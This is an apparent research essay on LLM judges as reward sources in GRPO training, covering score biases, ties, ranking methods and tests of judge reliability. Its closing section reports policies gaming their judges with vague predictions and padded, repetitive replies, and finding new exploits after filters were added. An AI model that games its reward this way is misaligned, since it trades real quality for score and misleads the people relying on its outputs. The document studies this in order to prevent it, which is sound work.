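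Group scoring doesn't remove a bias that affects some completions more than others. If the judge gives long answers an extra 0.1, they keep that advantage when it scores all four completions together.

It also doesn't correct for changes in how much of the scale the judge uses. A call that returned 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 would double every advantage in the table, so this group would count twice as much in the update. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference, which is a reason to include that step, although it causes problems elsewhere.

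The gaps between scores in a group affect GRPO's advantages, as well as their order, so OpenPipe goes too far when it says this scoring suits GRPO because only the relative rankings within a group matter. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 have the same order as 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, but the middle completion has an advantage of −0.2 in the first case and +0.2 in the second.

### When the scores tie, and when they should

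A judge that gives every completion the same score contributes nothing. Han and colleagues saw a case close to this in *Correct Is Not Enough*. Their policy writes out its reasoning about a programming problem, and a second, frozen model turns that reasoning into a program. Half of the reward depends on whether the program passes its tests. The other half is a quality score for the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning raises the second model's success rate.

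In one experiment, an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored the quality of completions one at a time. It gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 logged samples. If those maximum scores were distributed randomly, all four completions would have the maximum score in 83% of groups of four. Han and colleagues prove that when the quality score is constant, the expected reward ranks completions only by how often their programs pass, so the judge adds no information about which reasoning is better.

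The policy trained with the ordinary judge solved 51.5% of the test problems, slightly fewer than the 52.3% solved by a policy trained on the test results alone. A policy trained with a specially trained reward model solved 54.9%. That reward model had learned from groups that contained one sound piece of reasoning and several subtly flawed versions for the same problem. It then scored each completion separately, and on new mathematics problems it preferred the sound version to a flawed one in 99% of pairs. A scorer can therefore learn to make fine distinctions without seeing the group when it scores. Han and colleagues did not test whether the ordinary judge would also have made finer distinctions if it had read the whole group in one call.

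A group call makes identical scores less likely, because the judge can compare the completions and is usually prompted to separate them. But sometimes the completions should tie. For example, four predictions about the spreadsheet user might say that she will watch a video, call a friend, order lunch or read the news, and all be wrong in unrelated ways. A judge prompted to separate them might still return 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.10.

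| Group | Scores | Advantages | Advantages divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four equally wrong | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.10 | −0.05, 0, +0.05, 0 | −1.4, 0, +1.4, 0 |
| Real differences | 0.10, 0.40, 0.80, 0.50 | −0.35, −0.05, +0.35, +0.05 | −1.4, −0.2, +1.4, +0.2 |

The first group has a seventh of the second group's influence without the division and almost the same influence with it.

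When completions are equally good, the judge's bias toward longer or more confident answers probably decides their order in group after group, and the policy learns that bias. If the judge ranked them at random instead, the errors would largely average out over thousands of groups and mostly slow training down.

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, deal with this by letting the judge declare ties. Their policy answers questions about images, and a program checks the final answers. The judge sees only the completions with correct answers and sorts them by the quality of their reasoning into tiers, with as many completions in a tier as it likes. If n completions are correct, the one in question beats b of them and ties with c, and its raw score is

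s = (b + c/2) / (n − 1)

Suppose five of eight completions are correct, and the judge puts one in the top tier, two in the middle and two at the bottom. The raw scores for the three tiers are 1, 0.625 and 0.125. Such scores always average 0.5 across the correct completions, and subtracting that average leaves +0.5, +0.125 and −0.375. Each correct answer also earns 1 point, so the total rewards are 1.5, 1.125 and 0.625. The three wrong answers get zero. If all five correct completions tie, the judge changes none of the rewards.

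This only helps if the judge actually gives ties. The comparison also ignores the size of the gap, so a completion earns as much for being barely better than another as for being far better. When an outcome has been recorded, developers can instead define the scale by that outcome rather than by the other completions. If 0.1 means "no predicted action occurred", all four wrong predictions should get 0.1. Developers can also discard any group whose scores differ by less than the judge's scores typically vary between repeated calls.

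### How earlier items affect later scores

A language model writes its scores in sequence, and each one depends on the text before it, including earlier scores. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, document how this dependence can go wrong. They train a model to find the first mistake in a worked mathematics solution without any human labels. The training signal comes from a second use of the same language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Software places a plus or minus sign after each step, up to and including the proposed first mistake. The proposal scores well if the language model assigns a high probability to those signs.

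Gadetsky and colleagues joined about 13 marked solutions into one long text and scored them together, so that the earlier solutions and their plus and minus signs served as examples for the later ones. This was meant to make the scores more reliable. But the joint score also became very high when every solution carried the same verdict, either that the first step was wrong or that there was no mistake, regardless of what the solutions contained. This happened because the signs in the later solutions were easy to predict from the earlier ones.

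They fixed this with a penalty that applies only when more than about 75% of the verdicts, weighted by solution length, are of these two kinds. Changing that threshold made no significant difference to the results.

Scoring a group of completions differs from Gadetsky and colleagues' method in two ways. In their method, the model under training proposes the verdicts and can learn to propose whatever scores well, while an ordinary judge chooses its own scores. The completions in a GRPO group also answer the same prompt, whereas the 13 solutions can address different problems. But in both cases, earlier verdicts can influence later ones. If a judge has just given two predictions 0.2, it may be more likely to give the third 0.2 as well, and a low first score may lower the scores of the whole group. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, so an equal reduction to every score would cancel, but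 a reduction that grew from the first score to the last would penalize the later completions.

Randomizing the order of the completions prevents the same one from always losing because of its position, but the error remains in any single call. Developers can also ask the judge to compare every completion with the outcome in writing before it scores any of them, or average the scores from two calls with different orders. Two calls still take much less compute than a full set of pairwise contests.

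Despite this problem, Gadetsky and colleagues credit joint scoring with most of their success. They compared their trained model with the original language model, which judged each solution separately. On ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first mistake, the trained model's F1 score (which combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions) was 58.3 on school-level problems, up from 49.8 for the original, and 39.8 on the hardest olympiad problems, up from 26.6. They describe the comparison as controlled because both models share the same base model and prompt, but only theirs was trained further. A model trained on separate scores might also have improved, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from scoring the solutions together.

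### Counting wins and using ranks

If a judge's scores are unreliable, training can use its choices between responses instead. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one model, Qwen3-8B, to both write the responses and judge them in pairs. The model writes four responses to each prompt and compares each of the six pairs four times, with the order swapped in half of the comparisons. A response's reward is its share of wins over these 24 judgements, known as the Copeland method. To correct for length, the method also discards comparisons between responses of very different lengths and gives shorter winners more credit.

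Completions can be ranked by counting wins even when the judgements contradict each other. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one win, so they tie. Ou and colleagues also train the model as a judge, with a reward of +1 for each judgement that agrees with the overall ranking and −1 for each that contradicts it.

After a few dozen training steps, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers to general questions, rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. The best competing method reached 54.7%. A method in which the model scored its own responses one at a time ended at 51.3%, slightly below the starting point. These results are consistent with comparisons working better than individual scores, but the methods also used different training algorithms. Rewarding consistent judging is also a weakness, because if most of the judgements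 share a mistake, the ranking will contain it and the model will be rewarded for repeating it. A recorded outcome would provide a check that doesn't depend on the model's own judgements.

*GOPO* discards more information. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, argue that reward models learn from pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other, so they are better at ordering answers than at measuring the distance between them. GOPO keeps only the order. The completion with rank k in a group of G gets the advantage

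A = 2 − 4(k − 1)/(G − 1)

GOPO gives the best completion in a group an advantage of +2 and the worst −2, and spaces the rest evenly between them. In a group of four with scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.90, the advantages are −2, −0.67, +0.67 and +2. Ordinary GRPO would make only the last completion more likely. GOPO also favours the third, although it is hardly better than the first, and its advantages don't reflect how far ahead the fourth was.

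Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO on summarization and chat, using policies of 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters and eight completions per prompt. A reward model scored each completion separately. GOPO had higher reward-model scores throughout training, and with the 8-billion-parameter policy it reached GRPO's final score in 100 steps. At that point, a language model judge preferred GOPO's summaries to those of the finished GRPO model 52% of the time, so the two were about equally good.

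Some of this speed may come from larger updates. In a group of eight, GOPO's advantages have an average square of 1.71, while GRPO's have an average square of 1 after the division. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that GOPO's larger updates move the policy away from its starting point faster. A fair test of ranking itself would scale GOPO's advantages down to match GRPO's.

Ranks are particularly risky when luck affects the outcome, for the same reason that ranking forecasts encourages overconfidence. If a specific prediction beats a cautious one by 0.05 in 60% of cases and loses by 0.5 in the rest, training on ranks favours the specific one, even though its average score is lower. Where a formula can compute the reward, there is no reason to replace its numbers with ranks. A judge's scores are probably also worth keeping if they measure distance from the outcome even roughly.

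### Does comparing completions train better policies?

There is little published evidence on whether RULER, the best-known tool for group scoring, works better than separate calls to the same judge. OpenPipe, which makes RULER, reports that models trained with it slightly outperformed models trained with hand-written rewards on three of four tasks. That comparison doesn't show whether separate calls would have worked as well.

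Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, compared several ways of using one judge. The policy, a seven-billion-parameter model with web search, wrote eight long reports for each question. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, assessed the reports against criteria written for that question. In the tournament method, the judge picks winners from random groups of two or four reports. Each winner gets a point and advances, and the tournament is repeated up to eight times. The table gives overall scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of research reports.

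| Source of the reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calls, one overall score | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Separate calls, a score for each criterion | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| The same, with the GDPO algorithm | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Every pair of reports | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournaments, average of ten settings | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournaments, best setting | 52.3 | 55.1 |

The untrained policy scored 32.1, so training on a single overall score from separate calls helped at first, but the whole gain had disappeared by the end of the second pass. The comparison-based methods did not collapse this way. Yang and colleagues suggest that separate scores stop distinguishing between reports once the policy has learned to satisfy the easy criteria.

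The results are less clear about which kind of comparison is best. The setting that won after two passes, with groups of four and eight repeats, had been the worst of the ten after one pass. With results this unstable, the best setting wins partly by luck, and the ten settings averaged only 1.2 points above pairwise contests. The strong result for GDPO, a variant of GRPO for rewards with several parts, shows that separate scores can work nearly as well if the algorithm combines them differently. The same judge model supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so a bias specific to that judge would raise both.

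The tournaments did not always save compute compared with judging every pair. With eight reports, a knockout between pairs takes seven calls, so three repeats take 21 calls, while judging every pair takes 28. But the best setting used 24 calls with four reports in each, so the judge read 96 reports, compared with 56 when judging every pair. Tournaments also spread out the scores even when all eight reports are equally poor, because the judge still has to name winners and the software then stretches the points so that the lowest total becomes 0 and the highest becomes nearly 1.

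Yang and colleagues point out that with relative rewards, a report's reward depends on the other reports in its group, so the average reward can stay flat while every report improves. Developers therefore need a separate test to know whether the policy is getting better. This is less of a problem when completions are scored against a recorded outcome, provided the judge keeps to the scale and doesn't simply grade the completions against each other.

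Jia and colleagues come closer to directly comparing one group call with separate calls. They trained the same seven-billion-parameter policy both ways, using gpt-oss-20b as the judge and eight completions per question each time. Their main measure counts an answer only if it is correct and follows from the reasoning before it.

| Reward | Correct answers | Correct and supported by the reasoning |
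|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Correct answer only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Correct answer plus separate judge scores | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Correct answer plus group ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% |

Either kind of judging solved most of the problem that remained when only answers were rewarded. Group ranking added another 2.4 points, mostly from two of the five test sets. That gain is about 1.7 standard errors, treating the two results as independent samples of 2,500 questions. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this because both models answered the same questions, but chance differences between training runs make it less so.

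The two rewards also treated wrong answers differently. The separate scores were absolute, from 0 to 1, and went to every completion, including those with wrong answers. By Jia and colleagues' formula, a wrong answer whose reasoning the judge rated 0.9 would earn almost as much in total as a correct answer whose reasoning it rated zero. The group ranking gave nothing to wrong answers. Some of the 2.4 points could come from that rule, and the experiment can't separate its effect from the effect of scoring completions together.

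None of these studies scores completions against a later-observed outcome. LongNAP does, but its published ablations don't test group scoring, so the reason Shaikh and colleagues give for using it is plausible but untested in their setting. A proper test would keep the policy, the judge, the outcomes and the scale the same and change only how many completions the judge sees at once. Before any training, developers could learn a good deal by scoring the same stored groups several times, both as whole groups and one completion at a time, and counting how often the ranking of the completions changes.

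## Where the judge goes wrong even when the outcome is known

Without a recorded outcome, a judge has to work out the right answer before it can score other answers. According to *Do Before You Judge* (2025), a judge that answers the question first and uses its own answer as the reference judges less accurately on the questions it got wrong, because it marks down correct answers that differ from its own. An observed outcome removes this source of error. If the log records that a user opened the budget spreadsheet, edited a chart and emailed the file, the judge doesn't have to predict what she would do.

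The judge still has to score how close a prediction came to the outcome. In one example from Shaikh and colleagues, a person looked at charts of a training run and then switched to a terminal. A prediction that included the charts but not the terminal scored 0.6. In another, the person installed a software package and started a training run. The prediction that they would search for how to install the package, run a script and copy an install command scored 0.12. Both predictions were right about what the person was doing but wrong about many details. Giving more weight to intent would raise the second score, and giving more weight to exact steps would lower the first. Shaikh and colleagues prompt the judge to assess similarity as a whole, which leaves the weighting to the model.

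A log shows the order of events, but the judge has the same difficulty deciding how much that order should count. Emailing a spreadsheet before editing it is different work from editing it and then emailing it, but it hardly matters whether someone checks the weather before or after the news.

### When the judge disagrees with the record

Judges do not always grade by the reference answer they are given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with false ones and told 13 judges to grade by them. Some of the false answers were random answers of the same type, and others were plausible mistakes written by GPT-5. Each judge saw one candidate answer that matched the reference and one that did not, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the judges' accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, and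 FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time.

| Judge | SciQ, original answers | SciQ, random replacements | FreshQA, original answers | FreshQA, plausible replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 98.0% | 89.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 100.0% | 99.7% |

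GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell to the level of guessing. The errors were worst for candidates that matched the false reference, which the judges often rejected because they conflicted with what the judges had learned in training. When the false reference agreed with what the judge had learned, the problem nearly disappeared.

The FreshQA columns are closer to what happens in training, because recorded outcomes are true while random replacements can be absurd. These columns suggest a small problem for most judges. But later-observed outcomes fall after the judge's training data ends, and some of them are surprising. If a judge rejects correct predictions of events it treats as impossible, the policy loses reward for correctly forecasting unusual events. Lee and colleagues found that more detailed instructions, worked examples and prompts to reason step by step helped only to a limited extent.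 The table suggests that choosing a different judge would help more.

### Random and systematic error

The effect of a judge's error on training depends on whether the error is related to some feature of the text. Suppose a judge adds 0.05 to the score of the longest completion in each group of four. The group's average rises by 0.0125, so the longest completion's advantage is 0.0375 too high and the other three are each 0.0125 too low. Suppose each score also contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. In a single group, this typically changes the longest completion's advantage by 0.087, more than twice the effect of the length bonus. But the random errors tend to average out over many groups, while the bonus favors the longest completion every time.

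| Groups scored | Average effect of the length bonus | Typical size of the average random error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0375 | 0.0866 |
| 100 | 0.0375 | 0.0087 |
| 10,000 | 0.0375 | 0.0009 |

Random errors in the judge's scores slow training because many individual updates reward the wrong completion, but systematic errors change what the policy learns. For example, if the judge adds 0.05 to the score of the longest completion, one that deserves 0.38 receives 0.43 and is reinforced more than the best completion, which deserves 0.40. In a group of four equally good completions, if the judge makes no other errors, dividing by the standard deviation gives the longest an advantage of 1.73, whatever the size of the bonus.

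Judges that give yes-or-no verdicts can distort an average even if they ignore style. In a worked example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If a share θ of the answers is right, the judge will on average accept a share of

0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ

If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, an improvement in accuracy from 40% to 60% looks like an improvement from 54% to 66%. In GRPO, these errors shrink the expected difference in reward between right and wrong completions to 0.6 of its full size, but right completions still receive more reward on average. Errors are more serious when their rates vary with the text. If the judge accepts 30% of long wrong answers and 10% of short ones, a wrong answer gains 0.2 in expected reward just by being long.

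### Position in the prompt

Judges often favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between two answers without a reference answer, then swapped the two and asked again. On JudgeBench, a set of 620 difficult pairs, Llama-3.3-70B chose the same answer both times in only 69% of cases, and the best of the other existing judges tested did so in 79%. On RewardBench, where judges are generally more accurate, the judges' consistency ranged from 89% to 94%. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position matters most when the candidates are close in quality, which is common for completions sampled from one policy.

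The order in which score levels are listed can affect a judge's scores even when it reads one text at a time. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that choosing a score from a list of described levels resembles answering a multiple-choice question. Some models favour levels at the top of the list and others those at the bottom. Xu and colleagues placed each of five levels in every position equally often, so an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time when it scored news summaries without a reference answer, and 25% to 26% of the time when it scored two sets of chatbot replies with one.

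This bias can change which candidate wins. Xu and colleagues had each judge score four candidates per prompt, first with the levels in their usual order and then with scores averaged over ten orders. Depending on the judge, the top candidate changed on 15% to 36% of the prompts with a reference answer and 26% to 41% of those without one. The two sets of prompts also had different tasks, so the reference may not explain the gap. Some of the changes probably broke ties, since whole-number scores from a single order tie more often than averages over ten.

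Shuffling the completions in a group call doesn't address this bias, because it leaves the order of the scale unchanged.

### Length and detail

Shuffling the completions does not stop a judge from favouring the longest one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes judges that prefer longer answers even when the extra text is irrelevant or repetitive. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including length, and found that even strong ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several. That benchmark covers judging in general, so it gives little idea of the size of the length bias in a judge that compares short predictions with a log. Developers can measure this by adding a sentence with no new information to stored predictions and scoring both versions against the same outcome.

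Detail is harder to deal with, because a specific prediction that comes true deserves more credit than a vague one. The trouble comes when a judge rewards details that match the outcome and overlooks those that don't. Suppose an added detail has a probability c of being right. It raises the score by g if it is right and lowers it by l if it is wrong. On average, adding it changes the score by

c·g − (1 − c)·l

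Suppose a guessed detail has a 20% chance of being right, adds 0.05 to the reward if it is, and carries no penalty if it is wrong. Each extra guess then adds 0.01 on average, so the policy does best by guessing as much as it can. A penalty of 0.0125 for each wrong detail cancels that gain, and with a larger penalty, guessing lowers the average reward. HumanLM instructs its judge to penalize unsupported additions. LongNAP limits guessing by predicting a fixed number of actions, though each action can still contain several details.

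### Familiar and plausible wording

Judges may also favour text that resembles their own output, a bias known as self-preference. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) lists it among the documented weaknesses of model judges. Xu and colleagues cite an explanation based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. Judges tend to prefer text with low perplexity, and text from the same model or a closely related one usually has low perplexity.

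A judge's self-preference should matter less within a GRPO group than in a comparison between different models, because every completion comes from the same policy. But some completions will use wording more familiar to the judge, which will raise their scores as systematically as a bonus for length would. Developers can test for this by having another model paraphrase stored predictions and checking whether the scores change.

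Judges can also be too lenient towards predictions that merely sound right. *Do Before You Judge* reports that judges are better at recognizing correct answers than incorrect ones. Lee and colleagues' results with the original references suggest how large this effect is when the judge is given the right answer. On SciQ, Qwen-2.5-72B was 92.7% accurate when the wrong candidates were random answers and 84.7% accurate when they were plausible mistakes. If it treated the correct candidates the same way in both tests, it accepted plausible mistakes about 16 percentage points more often than random answers. The same calculation gives about 14 points for Qwen-3-30B. GPT-4o and GPT-5 showed no such leniency, and on FreshQA even the Qwen judges did slightly better with plausible mistakes, so the effect depends heavily on the judge and the questions.

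A judge has more room to be lenient with predictions of behaviour than with factual answers. "She will finish her work on the budget" fits a log in which the user edits a chart, corrects a total or closes the file. To score the prediction properly, the judge has to consider how many other outcomes it would have fitted equally well, which the recorded outcome doesn't show.

Leniency distorts training only when vague or plausible completions benefit from it more than specific ones do.

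### LongNAP's dependence on Gemini

Gemini models supply LongNAP's event descriptions, training rewards and main test scores, so an error in the descriptions or a bias in the judge affects both training and testing. For example, if the judge gives an extra 0.05 to predictions that mention scrolling, training will make LongNAP mention scrolling more often, and its test scores will rise even if its predictions are no more accurate.

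Simple self-preference cannot explain LongNAP's lead, because it would have helped the baselines in which Gemini wrote the predictions, and LongNAP beat the better of those by 0.11. Imitating the style of Gemini's descriptions doesn't seem to explain the lead either, since supervised fine-tuning trains directly on those descriptions and scored only 0.21. LongNAP may still have learned other preferences of the judge through the reward, which the other methods could not do.

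The human comparisons make it unlikely that the judge's preferences explain the whole 0.11 lead. But a win rate measures how often one prediction was better, not by how much, so those preferences could still explain part of it. The two researchers who made the comparisons may also share some of the judge's preferences, such as a liking for detail.

The researchers relied on Gemini's descriptions of what each person did, just as the judge had, so the comparisons do not test whether those descriptions are accurate.

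Shaikh and colleagues also tested the judge before they used it for training. They compared four ways of describing screen recordings, and the judge ranked them in the same order as two of the researchers did. The four methods had mean scores of 0.48, 0.57, 0.60 and 0.70 from the judge, and win rates of 19%, 45%, 50% and 86% from the researchers. This is good evidence that the judge can rank methods by their average quality. GRPO requires the judge to correctly rank four predictions that the same model made for the same moment, which is harder because those predictions usually differ much less.

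Much of this uncertainty would be easy to remove. A judge from another model family could rescore the stored test predictions, as HumanLM did with a different company's model. A different vision model could describe a sample of the test screenshots again. Both would probably have to be open models running on the university's own servers to satisfy its privacy rules. If LongNAP's lead stayed about the same, its reliance on Gemini would matter little.

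### Changing the prompt and the order

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends telling the judge to ignore the order of the answers and asking it for a detailed rationale before the verdict. Xu and colleagues tested whether similar instructions reduce the bias towards certain positions in a list of scores. The table shows how much of the original bias remained, averaged over six judges and two datasets without reference answers.

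| Change to the prompt | Remaining position bias |
|---|---|
| Describe the score levels in prose instead of a list | 121% |
| Tell the judge to ignore the order | 99% |
| Show the judge its earlier score and ask again | 94% |
| Ask it to check the levels step by step | 92% |
| Add two worked examples, one at each end of the scale | 66% |

Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Worked examples helped most, and developers can easily make them from recorded outcomes by writing one very good and one very poor prediction for each.

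Averaging over different orders brought the judges' scores closer to human ratings than repeating the same order did. Averaging over three orders gave 70% of the improvement from ten, and five gave 87%. Repeating the same order ten times gave only 8%, because Xu and colleagues ran the judges at a setting that produces nearly the same reply every time. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. However, the improvement was concentrated in strongly biased judges, and in 4 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, averaging over different orders was not detectably better than repeating one.

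The same idea works when a model ranks a whole list at once. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) describes earlier methods that combine rankings from several orders. One of them finds the ranking that disagrees least with all the others. The paper proposes fine-tuning the ranking model instead, with a correction first developed for people's tendency to click on the top search results. This could avoid the repeated calls, which add up when a training run needs thousands of groups.

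### Several judges and separate criteria

Averaging scores from judges of different families should reduce biases that the families don't share. This may work for position bias, because GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first score in Xu and colleagues' lists and Gemma-3-27B favoured the last. A preference for length is less likely to cancel out. If two of three judges add 0.05 to the longest completion's score and the third adds nothing, the average score still rises by 0.033.

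Qian and colleagues compared a panel of judges with a single judge, again without a reference answer. The panel, made up of large models that discussed their disagreements, chose the better answer on 94.5% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 90.5% for the single 32-billion-parameter judge. But the panel had 260 billion parameters in total and took almost three times as long. Its models were also larger than the single judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of having several judges.

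A checklist replaces one broad judgement with several narrow ones. For the spreadsheet user, the judge might check whether the prediction included the budget, a chart and the email. Developers can write the checklist from the recorded outcome, and set how much each part counts, before the judge sees any completions. They also need an item that penalises wrong additions, or a prediction that lists every possible action will score well.

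Kwok, Li and colleagues report on the LLM-as-a-Verifier project page that accuracy improves with separate criteria, repeated scoring and a finer scale. Their system picked the better of two attempts at command-line tasks 78.9% of the time. Using it to choose among several attempts raised the success rate from 81.8% to 86.4%. These figures reflect all three changes together, so they don't show how much the separate criteria contributed.

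Checklists can also introduce a new position bias. When Xu and colleagues asked for scores on several criteria in one prompt, moving a criterion within the prompt changed its average score by up to 0.80 on a five-point scale. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. Shuffling the criteria would address this, as would asking about each one separately, though asking separately requires more calls.

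### Training judges to be consistent

Developers can also train the judge. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in three stages in *FairJudge*. The model first learned to apply written criteria to examples. It then learned to prefer verdicts that stayed the same when the order, length or formatting of the answers changed. Finally, they used GRPO to reward it when its scores for individual answers agreed with its choices between them.

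Training raised the agreement between the eight-billion-parameter model's scores and its choices from 60.6% to 65.5% of cases, so about a third still contradicted each other. That test came from the same data pipeline as the training examples. Agreement with human labels on a separate test is a more useful measure, and it rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. It reached 75.7% without the stage aimed at order, length and formatting, so most of the improvement came from the other training.

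The judge in *JudgePanel* has 14 billion parameters and learned from written discussions between larger models. On JudgeBench, it made the same choice after the two answers were swapped in 82.6% of cases, only about three points more than the best existing judge. Its gain in accuracy was much larger, with the correct choice in both orders for 68.0% of pairs, compared with 54.7%. On RewardBench, two existing judges were slightly more consistent than the main version. Qian and colleagues' claim of the highest consistency on every benchmark is true only of a version with extra training for each benchmark's subject area.

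Consistency is a limited goal because a judge can be consistently wrong. A judge that always chooses the longer answer will pass every test that swaps the order of the answers. Its choices will also match the scores it gives each answer separately, if it scores longer answers higher.

### Checks by outsiders

People can catch errors that all the models share if they see the right evidence and have no stake in the result. The people who rated HumanLM's simulations of their own responses met both conditions. For predictions of behaviour, the best check would be to show users a few predictions at the end of the day and ask which came closest to what they did. Unlike the researchers in the LongNAP study, users could also point out errors in the log of their actions.

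A modest number of human labels is enough to correct the average success rate measured with a judge. If the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, developers can subtract 0.3 from the measured rate and divide the result by 0.6 to recover the true rate. With 200 wrong answers labelled by people, they could estimate the 30% to within about six percentage points. This makes the evaluation more accurate but doesn't improve the rewards, because the ranking within each GRPO group stays the same.

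To find a bias that affects the rewards, developers need human labels for whole groups of completions, along with each completion's length, level of detail and wording. They can then check whether the judge's errors correlate with any of these features. They have to repeat the check during training, because a policy that learns to exploit a bias will produce completions unlike those labelled at the start.

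## How a trained model exploits the score

When a policy's output doesn't affect the outcome, the policy can raise its reward either by predicting better or by exploiting the scoring. A judge's mistakes make exploitation easier, but a policy can exploit the scoring even when the judge makes no mistakes.

### Vague predictions and an accurate judge

Suppose a computer user has a 40% chance of watching a video next (A), a 30% chance of editing a chart in the budget (B) and a 30% chance of correcting the budget's totals (C). A judge always accurately rates how similar each prediction is to what she did. B and C have a similarity of 0.8, and A has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. A generic prediction, "she will carry on at her computer", gets 0.6 whichever outcome occurs. The expected reward for prediction x is the sum of p_j·s(x, j) over the three outcomes, where p_j is the probability of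 outcome j and s(x, j) is the similarity between x and j.

| Prediction | Reward if A | Reward if B | Reward if C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Watch a video | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| B. Edit a chart in the budget | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| C. Correct the budget's totals | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Carry on at her computer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

It is reasonable for B to earn more than A, because she will work on the budget 60% of the time. But the generic prediction earns the most without distinguishing between the outcomes. In a group containing these four completions, its average advantage is +0.045, compared with +0.025 for each budget prediction and −0.095 for the video. Training therefore favours the generic prediction, even though it is never the closest match.

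A proper scoring rule doesn't have this problem. If the policy assigns a probability to each outcome, its expected log score is highest (−1.089) when it gives the true probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. Spreading the probability evenly lowers the score slightly, to −1.099, and assigning 80% to the video lowers it to −1.471. But assigning these probabilities requires a list of possible outcomes, and nobody can list everything a person might do in the next two minutes.

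Developers can still reduce the reward for vagueness. If the judge's scale gave the generic prediction 0.2 instead of 0.6, the budget predictions would earn the most. Developers could also subtract the average score that the same prediction gets against outcomes from other moments. The generic prediction would then earn 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. If B averages 0.1 against other moments, it would still earn 0.48. The drawback is that this method requires additional judge calls.

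Counting wins instead of averaging scores would favor Prediction B. It beats the generic prediction whenever she works on the budget, so it wins 60% of their comparisons despite its lower average. The human comparisons of LongNAP's predictions are therefore more reassuring than its similarity scores alone. Generic predictions also probably score lower with LongNAP than in this example, because LongNAP has to predict eight separate actions and its judge gave only 0.20 to a prediction that named the right kind of website and little else.

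### Training on a judge and training on real replies

A policy has more to exploit when its judge makes mistakes. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) compared training on a judge's scores with training on the probability the model assigned to what a person really said. Shaikh and colleagues, including Gandhi, cite this experiment when they warn that longer training could lead LongNAP to exploit its judge.

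The policy, a Qwen model with three billion parameters, reads part of a conversation and predicts the next reply. The conversations come from DailyDialog, a set of about 13,000 dialogues that people wrote to resemble daily life. In one training method, the policy wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and a copy of the same Qwen model judged each reply against the real one. The judge awarded up to one point for similarity in meaning and up to one point for including the real reply's information. The other method used no judge and trained the policy to make the real reply more probable. Gandhi and colleagues tried each method with and without written reasoning before the reply.

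The evaluation measured the log-probability each model gave to real replies it had not seen. Two annotators also compared 100 replies from each model with the real replies, without knowing which were real, and chose the more natural and appropriate reply in each pair. If a model's replies seemed as good as the real ones, the annotators would choose them about half the time.

| Training | Mean log-probability of the real reply | Wins against the real reply |
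|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge scores, without reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge scores, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Probability of the real reply, without reasoning (supervised fine-tuning) | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Probability of the real reply, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose during training to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. The policy with the highest judge score gave the real replies the lowest probability. If the log-probabilities are averages per token, as their size suggests, a typical token of the real reply had a probability of about 3% before training. The best method raised this to 29%, and training on the judge's scores with reasoning lowered it to 0.004%.

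The log-probabilities alone don't prove that the policy exploited the judge, because they favour methods trained on them. A policy that learns to give its single best guess will also assign little probability to any other wording, even when its guess has the right meaning. The annotators' choices are stronger evidence, because they never preferred a judge-trained reply. These replies were long and repetitive, full of reassurance and needless questions, and some offered several alternative replies at once. This padding makes sense under the reward, because each extra remark might match something in the real reply and the judge didn't penalise additions. When Gandhi and colleagues added filters and a reward based on length, the policy learned other exploits.

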